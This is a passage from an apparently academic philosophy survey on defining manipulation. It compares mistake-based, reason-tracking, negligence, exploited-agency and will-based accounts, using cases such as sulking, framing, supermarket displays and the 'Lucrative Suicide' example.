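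The amendment may not be needed. Perhaps Rove's advice doesn't seem manipulative because he gave Bush relevant information and let him decide what to do with it. In a companion case, Dick Cheney gets the same decisions out of Bush by flattering his image of himself as a tough guy, and Barnhill does call that manipulation. The amendment also has an implausible result when someone carefully inflames a colleague's ambition until she betrays a friend and does very well out of it. If ambition typically serves the colleague's interests, and does so here, Barnhill's definition implies that she wasn't manipulated.

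### Well-meant influence

Noggle defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of rational standards, so on his account trying to improve a person's state of mind is never manipulative in itself. Gorin thinks a doctor whose framing helps a severely depressed patient choose well is a manipulator, but on Noggle's account the doctor is a counsellor.

Cohen agrees with Gorin's general point, and thinks that Noggle pays too much attention to the result of an influence and too little to how it works. He uses Freud's account of transference, in which patients direct at their therapist the love they once felt for a parent. As Cohen describes it, the therapist covertly invites this love to bring out secrets the patient is trying to hide. Even if the patient ends up acting as she thinks she should, Cohen finds it obvious that the therapist has manipulated her. He says that making people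 feel guilt they deserve can also be manipulative, because one can rebuke a person for a real wrong and still "rub it in" manipulatively.

Noggle has a reasonable answer to both examples. He already says in his 1996 paper that a counsellor may be pushy or cruel without being a manipulator, and this seems a fair description of someone who rubs it in. In a footnote, he counts putting someone into a bad state on the way to a better one as manipulation, though sometimes permissible. The therapist appears to be doing that, since the patient's love is misplaced while it lasts. The nurse may be doing it too, if she thinks the patient ought to take his medicine for the sake of his heart and not to please her.

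The depressed patient is a harder case, because the doctor's framing need not make her state of mind worse at any stage. Anyone who is sure that the doctor manipulates her will have to look for the fault outside her beliefs, desires and emotions.

Cohen also describes a beggar who follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop. The father often gives to charity, though he would not have stopped in the street. Now his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look frivolous beside the beggar's needs, so he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated the father, even though the father acted on his own values and had no faulty mental state. But one could also say that the beggar cleverly picked a moment when the father would notice what he already cared about, which is close to what Noggle means by counselling.

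The opposite problem also arises, because people often fall short of an ideal without being manipulated, as when a smart suit impresses an interviewer. Noggle has argued that a cafeteria manipulates customers by placing healthy food at eye level to influence their choice, because position has nothing to do with which food is best. Cohen replies that people with limited attention and a short lunch break are sensible to take what is in front of them. He suspects that we compare influences with what is customary, not with an ideal. If he is right, the account needs a threshold for how far short of the ideal is too far, and it is hard to see how to set one without relying on our existing sense of what is manipulative.

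### Pressure that leaves no faulty belief or emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general objection that charm, nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail do not obviously give people faulty mental states. In the encyclopedia's running example, Irving might threaten to sulk if Tonya doesn't do what he wants. Suppose she correctly expects a week of unpleasantness and dreads it about as much as it deserves. If she gives in, it is hard to say which of her beliefs or emotions is faulty.

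Noggle later proposed, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), that the fault lies in her choice. This idea became part of the "Mistake Account" he defends in his book *Manipulation* (2025). On this account, manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gets people to adopt a faulty mental state, and manipulative pressure gets them to choose against their better judgment.

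If Tonya thinks her plan is worth a week of sulking but gives in anyway, Irving has exploited her weakness of will, which is manipulation. If she decides that peace is worth more than the plan, she has made a sensible trade, so Irving hasn't induced a mistake, though he may have behaved badly.

The 1996 account already treated temptation as an attempt to produce akrasia. The newer claim is that unpleasant pressure works the same way, because people overreact to a nagging voice or a friend's bad mood just as they overreact to a drink. This explains why the rival in "Off the Wagon" seems so clearly manipulative. Unlike a definition of manipulation as simply "trickery or pressure", it also identifies something that nagging and lying have in common.

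Cohen doubts that pressure always involves a mistake. His criticisms came out in the same year as Noggle's book and address the 2020 version of Noggle's account, but the claim about akrasia is in both. (The two have since written replies to each other for a special issue on manipulation, as its editors, De Marco and Davies, announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*.) Cohen returns to the camping trip, where giving in is wise once the children are cheering, and so is not akratic. Noggle can try to set this case aside as situational, as Barnhill does.

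Cohen's next example is harder to dismiss. You keep wavering between two options, although one is clearly better by your own standards and everyone knows you will eventually choose it. A friend worries that you will miss your chance and hurries you until you are anxious and irritated and shout that you'll take the better one. The friend pressures you, but you choose what you think best. Noggle might say that your anxiety is itself a faulty state, which the friend induces for a good purpose. But if the chance is about to disappear, some anxiety is appropriate.

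Cohen also denies that manipulation depends on how disproportionate a response is to the pressure. Offering someone money may seem like an ordinary incentive when an equally tempting offer of sex would seem manipulative. He also thinks that a healthy person is somewhat open to pressure from others, without calculating each time whether it is worth resisting. Giving way a little more than the incentives justify may then be part of living with other people rather than a mistake.

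A child nagging for an ice cream is a simple test of this disagreement. If the parent would rather buy the ice cream than listen to another half hour of pleading, buying it is not akratic, and the Mistake Account implies that the child's pressure was not manipulative. Anyone who still calls the child manipulative needs a different explanation.

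## Good reasons used to manipulate

A parent who buys an ice cream to end a child's pleading may be making a sensible choice. Gorin goes further and argues that people can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments. If he is right, a person can reason and choose well while being manipulated.

He argues against what he takes to be the dominant view among philosophers, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. These are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to weigh options against one's beliefs and values, to adjust those beliefs and values in light of new information, and to act on one's judgement of what there is most reason to do. He suspects that part of the view's appeal comes from a moral assumption. If manipulation is bad and rational persuasion is good, it seems that nobody could do both at once.

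### Bypassing and subverting reason

An influence bypasses people's rational capacities if it doesn't engage those capacities at all. In one of Alfred Mele's cases, a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into being industrious. Ordinary manipulators can't do this, and many depend on their targets' ability to reason. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate, Jones, who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. The trick works only on voters who can infer that Jones is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

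One could say that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning without bypassing it. On the first reading of "subvert" that Gorin considers, a manipulator actively interferes with reasoning by producing a state of mind in which it can't work properly. In an example he takes from Eric Cave, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play makes a companion miss it with them by stirring up the companion's compulsion to check the stove. Officials who frighten the public before introducing a security bill do the same, because frightened people give safety too much weight. But Dr. Rasmussin, who told Ms. Jackson a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate, only used a bias she already had.

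Gorin therefore tries a wider reading, on which a manipulator stops someone's rational capacities from serving their function, which is to help people achieve their own ends, given what they believe and value. This reading covers the case of Ms. Jackson, whose bias worked against her own aims, but not the case of the doctor whose framing helps a depressed patient choose as she would on reflection.

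It also does not cover a case called "Lucrative Suicide". Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and takes his own life. James has not frightened him or exploited a cognitive bias, and Jacques acts consistently with everything he believes.

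The natural reply is that Jacques, though consistent, made a terrible mistake. On the widest reading, people's rational capacities are supposed to guide them toward what they really have reason to do, and James led Jacques away from that. This is close to Claudia Mills's view that manipulators knowingly disguise bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that her definition would need an addition to cover James, who exploited Jacques's existing belief that atheism was a good reason to die but never claimed this himself.

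Gorin thinks even the widest reading fails. Mills observed that a bad reason can work as well as a good one for a manipulator. A good reason can also work as well as a bad one, so someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works best.

Gorin gives two examples. In "Trust Me", a man plans to tell you an egregious lie in two months. To gain your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked truths, and criticising other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country permanently and never tells the lie. Gorin says that if you read the man's journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you, although he had only helped you believe and choose well.

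In "Global Warming", Candidate Green is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win on that issue, so she asks polling experts what voters care about. On everything except emissions, she adopts the most popular position, whether or not she supports it, and argues for it persuasively. After winning, she aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively, even if we suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones and people therefore had good reasons to vote for her platform.

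### What the manipulators kept to themselves

Someone who believes manipulation requires deception can accept nearly all of this. Jones wants religious voters to believe falsely that he shares their faith. The man in "Trust Me" wants you to think he is honest with you while he is planning to lie. Gorin says you had good reason to trust the man, because he was never going to get the chance to lie. But this shows only that your trust was safe. You still had a false belief about his intentions, which he had spent two months creating.

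Whether Green deceives anyone depends on details Gorin leaves open. If she argues for policies she privately rejects as though she believed in them, she deceives voters about her opinions. If she presents emissions as a minor item in her programme, she deceives them about her priorities. If she avoids suggesting anything about her priorities, she keeps voters ignorant of them. Goodin would call that deceptive, though it isn't deception on the traditional analysis.

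Gorin doesn't say whether Jacques knows about the inheritance. We naturally imagine that he doesn't, and that he thinks his cousin James is interested in whether God exists. If James encourages this impression, he deceives Jacques about his purpose even though every argument he gives is sincere or sound.

Noggle's account can also cover some of these cases. Gorin treats Noggle's 1996 account as a version of the widest reading, on which manipulators aim at behaviour that they think reasons don't support. But Noggle's definition concerns beliefs, desires and emotions, which can be faulty even when the behaviour they lead to is not. The man in "Trust Me" tries to create more trust than he knows he deserves. Green thinks global warming is the most important problem of the day and keeps her plans for it out of the voters' deliberations, much as Noggle's charity keeps its overheads from its donors.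 So Gorin's examples are better evidence that manipulation need not lead to bad decisions than that it need not involve faulty beliefs, desires or emotions.

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) describes a persuader who is harder for Noggle to classify because she has no ulterior motive. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that she thinks would mislead him into rejecting her position, so she leaves them out and persuades him with accurate and relevant reasons. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". But by her own standard, Anna is protecting Bob from a distraction, so on Noggle's account she isn't manipulating him. If her position is correct, Bob doesn't acquire a false belief about abortion either.

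Breakey argues that Anna fails to respect Bob's consent and his ability to think for himself. Persuaders usually present their case as thorough and frank because that makes it more convincing, and Bob has not agreed to hear only some of the reasons. If Anna gives the impression that she has told him everything relevant, he does have a false belief about how complete the discussion was.

Breakey also says it isn't rational manipulation if Bob has a compelling reason to expect such omissions. We expect salespeople to give only the case for their product, and jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some information from them. This exception fits the deception criterion rather well, since people who expect a one-sided case aren't misled by one. Breakey makes another exception for someone who leaves out a fact only because there is no time to discuss it.

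### If James admits his plan

Suppose James hides nothing. Before presenting his arguments, he tells Jacques that he stands to inherit, that he hopes Jacques will lose his faith and kill himself, and that he has chosen the arguments for this purpose. The arguments are as strong as in the original case, and Jacques still accepts them after careful thought.

The other two manipulators would probably have failed if they had been so open. One was preparing an egregious lie, and nobody would have trusted him if he had said so. The other, Green, might have lost the election. If she had told voters that she took the rest of her platform from opinion polls but would carry it out, and they had elected her anyway, it would look more like a bargain than manipulation.

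Several writers use disclosure as a test. Breakey says rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test" because it can't work if the other person understands and consents to it. *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. James passes Breakey's test in the altered case. Jacques can discount what he hears, look for counterarguments, or consult someone who won't profit from his death.

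James is still doing something monstrous, but it is less clear that he is manipulating Jacques. A prosecutor who hates the defendant can present an honest case. One reason to call James a manipulator anyway is that he may be exploiting a mistake. If he thinks a life without God is well worth living, he is letting Jacques act on a reason that James considers terrible, without telling him so. But if he admits this too, and explains why he disagrees, it is hard to point to anything manipulative except his motive.

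The rival in "Off the Wagon" is also completely open, yet he still seems manipulative. He relies on a craving that can override his colleague's judgement, whereas the fully open James relies on his cousin's judgement. If this explanation is right, Gorin's cases are only weak evidence against the deception criterion, since they seem manipulative largely because of what the influencers hide. "Off the Wagon" is still a counterexample to the criterion.

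### Dennett on spin doctors

In his 2012 essay *Erasmus: Sometimes a Spin Doctor Is Right*, Daniel Dennett argued instead that influencing people's decisions isn't manipulative as long as it involves their rationality.

One reply is that this account of the difference is at best incomplete. Many factors influence a rational decision, and which reasons a person endorses, without the person noticing. Other people can adjust these factors. For example, the shoppers who preferred the "cash discount" were reasoning about prices, and the wording on the sign influenced their conclusion. If such factors always affect how people reason, the involvement of reason cannot be enough to distinguish manipulation from mere influence.

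Renzo (2021), *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, contains a simpler counterexample, though the paper uses it for another purpose. Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb and kill many innocent people. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. Her rationality is fully involved, and Al manipulates her by relying on it.

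Dennett could say that an influence must engage people's reason without misleading it, which would exclude Al. But he would then have to say what counts as misleading someone's reason, and Gorin's examples would be relevant again.

### Influence that does not track reasons

In a 2018 chapter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gorin proposes that manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". He adds that this failure need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality.

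One way to understand tracking is to ask what the influencer would have done if the reasons had been different. An honest doctor who recommends an operation would stop recommending it if they learned that the patient didn't need it. Green would have argued for the opposite policies if they had been more popular, and the man in "Trust Me" would presumably have given bad advice if that had been the best way to gain your trust. Neither influencer is guided by the good reasons their targets respond to.

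On Gorin's account, the influencer's failure to track reasons has to be deliberate. A manipulator doesn't need to want or even expect the target to make a mistake. Werner notes that Gorin has called his account similar to Noggle's, but they differ here, since Noggle's manipulator tries to produce a state of mind that he considers faulty. Gorin's account also implies that the fully open James is a manipulator, because James would have used whatever arguments worked.

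The account may count too many people as manipulators. A defence lawyer presents the best available arguments for a client and would have done the same for another client with a different story. A car seller on commission may praise a good car truthfully, but would also have found something nice to say about a worse one. It seems harsh to call them manipulators if everyone knows their role and everything they say is true and relevant.

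More generally, the encyclopedia entry argues that reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and that we can't properly evaluate the account until we know which kind a manipulator fails to track. For example, Jacques's beliefs gave him a subjective reason to die once he became an atheist, but he had no objective reason to if those beliefs were mistaken.

### Not caring whether reasons are revealed

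Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to care about. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which manipulators choose a method because it gets results and don't care whether it helps the other person recognise and act on the reasons there are.

One of Klenk's examples is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. In another, a politician makes sexist remarks because he expects them to anger his opponents and expects that anger to put off undecided voters. Klenk thinks both politicians manipulate people, even though the arguments given to voters are good and the opponents' anger is reasonable.

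Klenk also discusses a school cafeteria manager who arranges the dishes to promote healthy food. Klenk denies that the manager is trying to make the students fall short of any ideal, since the manager just wants them to eat salad. If they choose it for poor reasons, the manager is willing to accept that side effect. Klenk compares this attitude to bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speaking without caring whether what one says is true.

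On this account, manipulation can be unintentional. People who sulk because they are consumed by a need to get their way may have no scheme or even realise what they are doing, but they can still be negligent. The account also gives a reason to call the child nagging for ice cream a manipulator, because the child didn't care whether giving in was a sensible trade for the parent, even if it was.

Klenk states the idea more precisely as two conditions, and he says that someone who breaks either one manipulates. First, the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Second, the chosen method does reveal reasons. He adds the second condition because of a problem about Mr Spock, the logical alien from *Star Trek*. Suppose you can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs, which always reveal reasons. The first condition then can't identify you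 as a manipulator, even if you use the proofs purely to get your way.

But the second condition doesn't seem to help, because the proofs satisfy it as well. It also has the unwelcome result that a conscientious teacher counts as a manipulator if their explanation is so muddled that it reveals nothing. If we instead required manipulators to break both conditions, the politician with the good environmental arguments would not count as one, since her arguments do reveal reasons. It would probably be better to drop the second condition and ask whether influencers would have been willing to use a method that revealed no reasons if an effective one had been available.

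Klenk rejects a rival view on which manipulators don't care whether the *outcome* is reasonable for the other person. He thinks it is too demanding. A marketer can put up a poster listing the actual benefits of a new medicine without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past, and this isn't manipulation. On Klenk's own view, however, the marketer must care that the poster informs people to avoid manipulating them. A marketer who would happily have replaced it with an empty jingle would be manipulating people, even with the same poster.

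Klenk has more trouble separating manipulation from coercion. He says coercers rely on giving their victims a good reason to comply, while manipulators are not concerned with reasons in this way. Yet one of his examples of manipulation is a husband, Mark, who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark's threat works by giving her a strong reason to eat. Klenk could say that the threat creates a reason instead of revealing one she already had, but so does a robber's threat, which is coercion.

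He accepts that his definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. Lovers may manipulate each other, and parents often manipulate young children by getting them to do things without explaining why. Whether this is wrong depends on the context. In his view, it becomes less acceptable as children grow older and better able to respond to reasons.

### Turning people's own reasoning against them

In a 2021 article, Massimo Renzo keeps the idea that manipulators intend to lead people astray. He says they intentionally give people apparent reasons that don't match the reasons those people actually have. Knocking someone out would also stop them from acting on their reasons, but it wouldn't be manipulation, because manipulators use their victims' ability to deliberate. For example, Tom Sawyer's friends decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting a fence after Tom pretends to enjoy it.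 Renzo thinks manipulation is so insidious because the more its victims try to do what they have reason to do, the more they fail.

He developed the account further in 2025. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he defines manipulation as "intentionally exploiting our capacity to exercise our practical agency" to undermine our efforts to respond adequately to our reasons for action. Practical agency is, roughly, the ability to decide what to do and act on the decision.

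People can respond badly to their reasons by doing something those reasons don't support, or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Someone might play on your insecurity to make you oppose an anti-discrimination policy at work that you have reason to support. Or someone might persuade you to support the policy only to impress your boss. Manipulation of the second kind can be well meant, as with Barnhill's flirting nurse. Gorin complained that Noggle had overlooked manipulators who aim at behaviour they think is well supported by reasons.

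Deception is only one of the methods that Renzo mentions. Psychological pressure is another, so his account doesn't require manipulators to deceive.

On Renzo's view, manipulation requires intention. If a maid accidentally leaves Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, and Othello concludes that his wife is unfaithful, the maid has misled him but not manipulated him. Renzo's view also fits less well than Klenk's with the idea that people can manipulate by sulking without realising what they are doing.

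The table shows what each account requires and how it seems to treat two difficult cases.

| Account | The influencer's state of mind | The fully open James | A child who nags until buying ice cream is sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-tracking (Gorin) | Deliberately lets something other than reasons guide the influence | Manipulates | Manipulates, if the failure to track reasons is deliberate |
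| Negligence (Klenk) | Does not care whether the method reveals reasons, perhaps without realising it | Manipulates, if any effective method would have done | Manipulates |
| Exploited agency (Renzo) | Intends the target to respond badly to reasons | Manipulates, if he means to lead Jacques away from his real reasons | Does not manipulate, if the parent responds well to the reasons |

Renzo's account has the most trouble with "Global Warming". Green's supporters voted for good policies because they were good, which looks like an adequate response to their reasons. Renzo could say that Green's hidden plan gave them a reason to vote for someone else. But if her emissions policies were good for the country too, it is hard to say what that reason was, unless voters have a reason to want candidates to be frank.

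Renzo uses Bianca's case to explain how manipulation can matter morally even when it leaves someone's rational capacities intact. Bianca is as able to think and choose as she would be if an optical illusion had made her believe that Clint had a bomb, so Renzo accepts that she is equally responsible for attacking Clint in both cases. But if Clint could save himself by killing either Bianca or Al, Renzo argues that Clint ought to kill Al, because Al wronged Bianca by misleading her and now owes it to her to bear the harm of stopping the attack. If an optical illusion had misled her instead, nobody would owe her this, and she might have had to bear that harm herself.

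## Acting against a person's will

When Al tricked Bianca into attacking Clint, she chose to attack him, but she didn't want to hurt an innocent man. Will-based accounts of manipulation start from this kind of mismatch between what a person does and what she wants. They can also cover manipulation without deception. The recovering alcoholic in "Off the Wagon" knew what her rival was doing, but he still got her to drink even though she wanted to stay sober.

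Goodin required deception as well. Whether the condition about a person's will could define manipulation on its own depends on what a person's will is, and philosophers have understood it in several ways.

### A tired shopper

A supermarket example shows how manipulation and deception differ. I adapt it from *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* (Cholbi, 2014). Maria has decided to cut down on sweets. After an hour of comparing prices and labels, she reaches the checkout tired. The shop keeps chocolate there because tired people find it harder to resist, and she buys a bar. Nobody has deceived her about the chocolate or its price.

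A new manager then replaces the chocolate with fruit, expecting tired customers to take whatever is in front of them. The next week Maria buys a pear, though she would have bought chocolate if it had still been there.

Noggle reads Goodin as saying that a person's putative will is what she would have decided without the influence. On this reading, both displays went against Maria's putative will, since each changed what she bought. But so did her doctor, who had persuaded her to cut down on sweets by showing her test results and explaining them honestly. If changing what people would have done were enough for manipulation, every successful argument would be manipulative, and so would a warning that a bridge has collapsed.

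Argument can change what a person wants, and successful manipulation often does too. The doctor changed what Maria wanted, so one could reply that she was no longer acting against her will when she cut down. But voters who believe a dishonest candidate also want to vote for him by the time they reach the polling station. Both argument and manipulation can go against what people wanted beforehand, but often neither goes against what they want afterwards.

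Goodin's question about deception excludes the doctor, but anyone who drops it needs another way to exclude honest persuasion.

The same reading can also be too narrow. Suppose a man spends a week making a friend feel guilty about moving abroad, without knowing that she has already decided to stay. He makes no difference to her decision, but he still behaves manipulatively.

Whitfield can explain this because he considers manipulation from the influencer's side. On his account, manipulators try to make people want, intend or do something other than what the manipulators *believe* those people want or intend. In one of his cases, callers falsely tell minority voters that their polling places have closed. The callers presumably believe these people intend to vote. In another, a legislator undermines an alliance between two colleagues so that each will have to offer him a partnership instead.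 Whitfield thinks liberal political thought has focused too much on coercion, and he wants a concept for other interference that may also need justifying.

But Maria's doctor believed that she wanted to go on eating sweets, and tried to change that. Whitfield therefore needs his other condition, about obscured and deniable intentions, to exclude the doctor, much as Goodin needs deception. Whitfield's condition about the will also depends heavily on what influencers believe. A manager who believes that customers want chocolate and only need reminding isn't trying to change what she thinks they want. A salesman convinced that all his customers secretly want a bigger car could never meet the condition by selling them one.

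### Worn-down resistance

Cholbi wrote about tired shoppers because of research on "ego depletion", the idea that exercising self-control makes it harder to do so again soon afterwards. He argues that people can exploit this by designing environments that wear down willpower. Brooks (2017) explains in *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion* that Cholbi calls this "ambient manipulation" because the environment can encourage a choice even when its designers are absent.

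On Brooks's reading, the important point is that worn-down people act against their settled judgement, meaning what they would think best outside the shop with all their reasons in view. They may not realise this, because tiredness can produce desires that stop them from recognising their own judgement. At the checkout, Maria may simply think that she is hungry and needs some sugar. Her action then conflicts with what she values on reflection, but not with what she thinks at that moment.

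Brooks doubts that depleted willpower explains why tired people reach for chocolate in particular, since low willpower should make willing anything harder. He also thinks Cholbi underestimates character, because a truly temperate person would not want the chocolate no matter how long the shopping took.

The psychology is disputed too. Researchers have failed to replicate some ego-depletion findings, and Baumeister and Vohs (2016), leading defenders of the theory, concede that the early idea of a brain running out of fuel "is no longer tenable". They defend a revised version in which people cut back on effort before their energy is gone. Cholbi's philosophical point could hold without either version, as long as tiredness sometimes makes people easier to lead away from their settled judgement.

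Whether an influence went against Maria's reflective values distinguishes her cases better than whether it went against the decision she would otherwise have made. The chocolate went against those values, but the pear did not, and neither did the doctor's advice, because it appealed to her concern for her health.

Still, honest argument can change what people value on reflection. A lifelong pacifist might come to support a war after a long and fair discussion with a friend. We could say that her reflective values include whatever she would accept after hearing good arguments, but then anyone trying to influence her could too easily claim to be serving her real will. The manager who sells Maria chocolate could insist that she would value small pleasures if she thought about it properly.

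### What people would accept if they knew

Another approach is to ask whether people would object if they knew what the influencer was doing and why. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea develop a version of this in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*. Their hypothetical disclosure test is for influences that come without a stated reason, such as how a shop arranges its food. To apply it, we consider what the influencer would say if they intended to give relevant and truthful information.

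For the fruit, the statement might be that customers are more likely to choose what is in front of them and that the shop wants to encourage healthy eating. Some supermarkets would have to say that they give the best places to the suppliers who pay most. Dowding and Oprea suggest considering how embarrassed the influencer would be to make such a statement, or asking whether the people affected would feel manipulated if they heard it. They suspect that people who agreed with the reasons would not feel manipulated.

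These can give different answers. A shameless manager might openly explain why the chocolate is there to customers who resent it. Agreeing with the reasons may not be enough either, since Maria could think the shop is right about fruit and still dislike being steered.

Dowding and Oprea use the test to measure how manipulative an influence is, and a separate rule to decide whether it is manipulative at all. To avoid manipulating, influencers must offer reasons that they themselves find suitable and intend to be truthful about relevant facts and their own intentions. By that rule, the fruit display is manipulative if the shop doesn't explain it, but only mildly so.

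Greenspan considers a similar condition for justified manipulation, that the person would endorse the means as well as the end. One of her examples shows why the means matter. A committee has to decide whether to give a female academic tenure, and her colleagues don't want to be seen criticising her, so they put a woman known for her high academic standards in charge. The woman in charge may know why they chose her, value the standards they are exploiting, and share their opinion of the candidate, but still resent being used as a puppet. Greenspan thinks that the problem with manipulation, where there is one, is unfair terms of social exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing".

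The table shows whether each influence on Maria goes against her will.

| What we take her will to be | Chocolate at the checkout | Fruit in its place | The doctor's honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she would otherwise have decided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the influencer takes her to want | Yes, if the manager thinks customers would rather not buy it | Yes, if the manager thinks customers would rather have chocolate | Yes |
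| What she values on reflection | Yes | No | No |
| What she would accept if she knew everything | Yes, if she would resent the shop's reasons | No, unless she objects to being steered | No |

### Manipulation that serves a person's own will

If manipulation has to go against what people value on reflection, nobody can manipulate people into doing what they value. Several cases seem to conflict with this.

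Gorin thinks that the doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient manipulates her, even though the doctor serves her reflective will. In Greenspan's more ordinary example, someone cheers up a melancholy friend by drawing his attention to the good things in his life. The friend may want to dwell on his misfortunes at the time, and telling him the plan might ruin it. He may reject the influence before it works but accept it afterwards.

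Many people would say that the doctor and the friend are just being helpful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a case that is harder to describe that way. Tonya has made an autonomous decision to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The entry doesn't specify the tactic, so suppose he gets Tonya's sister to visit and, in front of the sister, repeats everything Tonya swore on the day she left, so that she will be too ashamed to return. Everything he says is true, and Tonya sees what he is doing. She stays away from her partner, which is what she values on reflection.

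Irving has not deceived Tonya or led her away from what she values. If he has manipulated her, then manipulation requires neither deception nor acting against someone's reflective will. One could deny that he manipulated her, since he reminded her of promises she had good reason to keep. But he relied on her embarrassment in front of her sister, which has little to do with why she should stay away.

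According to the encyclopedia entry, it is plausible that Irving's influence is justified on balance but still somewhat wrong, because it would have been better to help Tonya without manipulating her. This is difficult to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, since Irving helped Tonya carry out an autonomous decision. One possible reply, suggested in the entry, is that he briefly undermined her autonomy while supporting it overall.

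A defender of a will-based account could answer that people also have wishes about *how* others influence them. If Tonya wanted to make up her mind without being shamed, Irving went against that wish. Renzo makes the related point that someone who manipulates you toward your own goal still doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

This answer works only if Tonya objects to the method. Suppose she had told Irving when she left to stop her from going back by any means he could think of. It seems more natural to say that she gave him permission to manipulate her than that her permission made the shaming something other than manipulation. According to Dowding and Oprea, T. M. Wilkinson takes a similar view of nudges. He argues that manipulative nudges are acceptable if the target consents, because they then do not reduce autonomy. For example, a person might allow a trainer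 to nudge them into exercising more.

Permission to act against a person's will has limits. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could withstand the sirens. Greenspan imagines a disloyal crew using the opportunity to mutiny, which would violate Ulysses's autonomy even though he had willingly put himself in their power.

Deception can also serve someone's will. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler 2012) gives the example of a friend whose wife is coming home from military service in Iraq and wants to surprise him. She asks you to get him to the airport, so you make up a story about needing his help there. Without the story, he would have stayed at home. By Goodin's test, you manipulated him if his putative will is what he would have decided without the story, but not if it is what he values on reflection, because he would much rather be there and the surprise is part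 of the pleasure.

### People with no view, and people whose wants others have shaped

Many people have no settled will for an influence to go against. One example is an undecided voter who picks the first name on the ballot, where an election official has put an ally. The official can't have overridden her preference, because she had none. Asking how she would have voted without the influence doesn't help either, since every ballot has to list somebody first. A random order would remove the official's advantage, but it would not reveal whom she wanted. The patients in framing experiments may be in a similar position if the wording partly creates their preference.

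Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberately choosing the order or framing of options isn't manipulative, because they have to be presented somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example in which passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

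The comparison shows that we can object to what someone does on purpose even if something like it would have happened by accident. It is less helpful with the undecided voter, because Jones's rival plainly wanted to stay on the train, while she has no preference between the candidates. The voter's complaint would have to be that the official used her indecision for his own purposes. She would probably make that complaint if he told her what he had done, so asking what she would accept still gives an answer.

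Asking whether an influence acts against a person's will is less useful when an earlier influence has changed what the person would accept. Martin and Strudler imagine that you love dogs but your spouse, a neuroscientist, hates them. She secretly implants in you just enough new desires that you wholeheartedly give your schnauzer to the pound. You are doing what you now want, and your new desires fit well with your other ones. Learning the truth would be unsettling, but you might not know whether to take the dog back, because you have no other set of values to judge by.

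They contrast this with a case in which scientists secretly put a man's brain in a vat and give it the experience of eating pancakes for breakfast. His desires are unchanged, and on learning the truth he could say at once that these are not even pancakes. The contrast suggests that people who discover a deception can usually judge it by the values they had all along. If the manipulator changed those values, they may no longer have a basis for objecting.

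Advertising might do something similar more slowly. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire". Suppose a child who has never thought about breakfast cereal sees hundreds of cartoons advertising one brand, and as an adult wants it wholeheartedly. The advertisers did not go against any view the child had about cereal, and the shop that later sells it to him gives him what he wants. A will-based account could therefore miss the manipulation at both stages.

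One remedy is to exclude desires shaped by manipulation from a person's will, but this would be circular. Parents, friends and teachers have shaped most of what anyone wants, and we don't usually disown those desires. We would therefore have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence before we could say what a person's will is, when the appeal to the will was supposed to help us recognise manipulation.

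### Buss's argument about autonomy

Much of the appeal of will-based accounts comes from the value of autonomy, or governing one's own choices. But Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has relatively little to do with why deception and manipulation are wrong.

Manipulators do not take away people's ability to choose, and usually depend on it. Martin and Strudler set out the argument as it applies to deception. People act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception does not prevent this, so it doesn't undermine autonomy, and if it is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason. One of Buss's examples is Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, and then abandons her. Cordelia chose to love him for reasons that seemed good to her.

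Second, Buss denies that autonomous people would rationally reject manipulation. She says it is everywhere in human life and is often harmless or even valuable. Courtship, for example, often involves manipulation and may require it.

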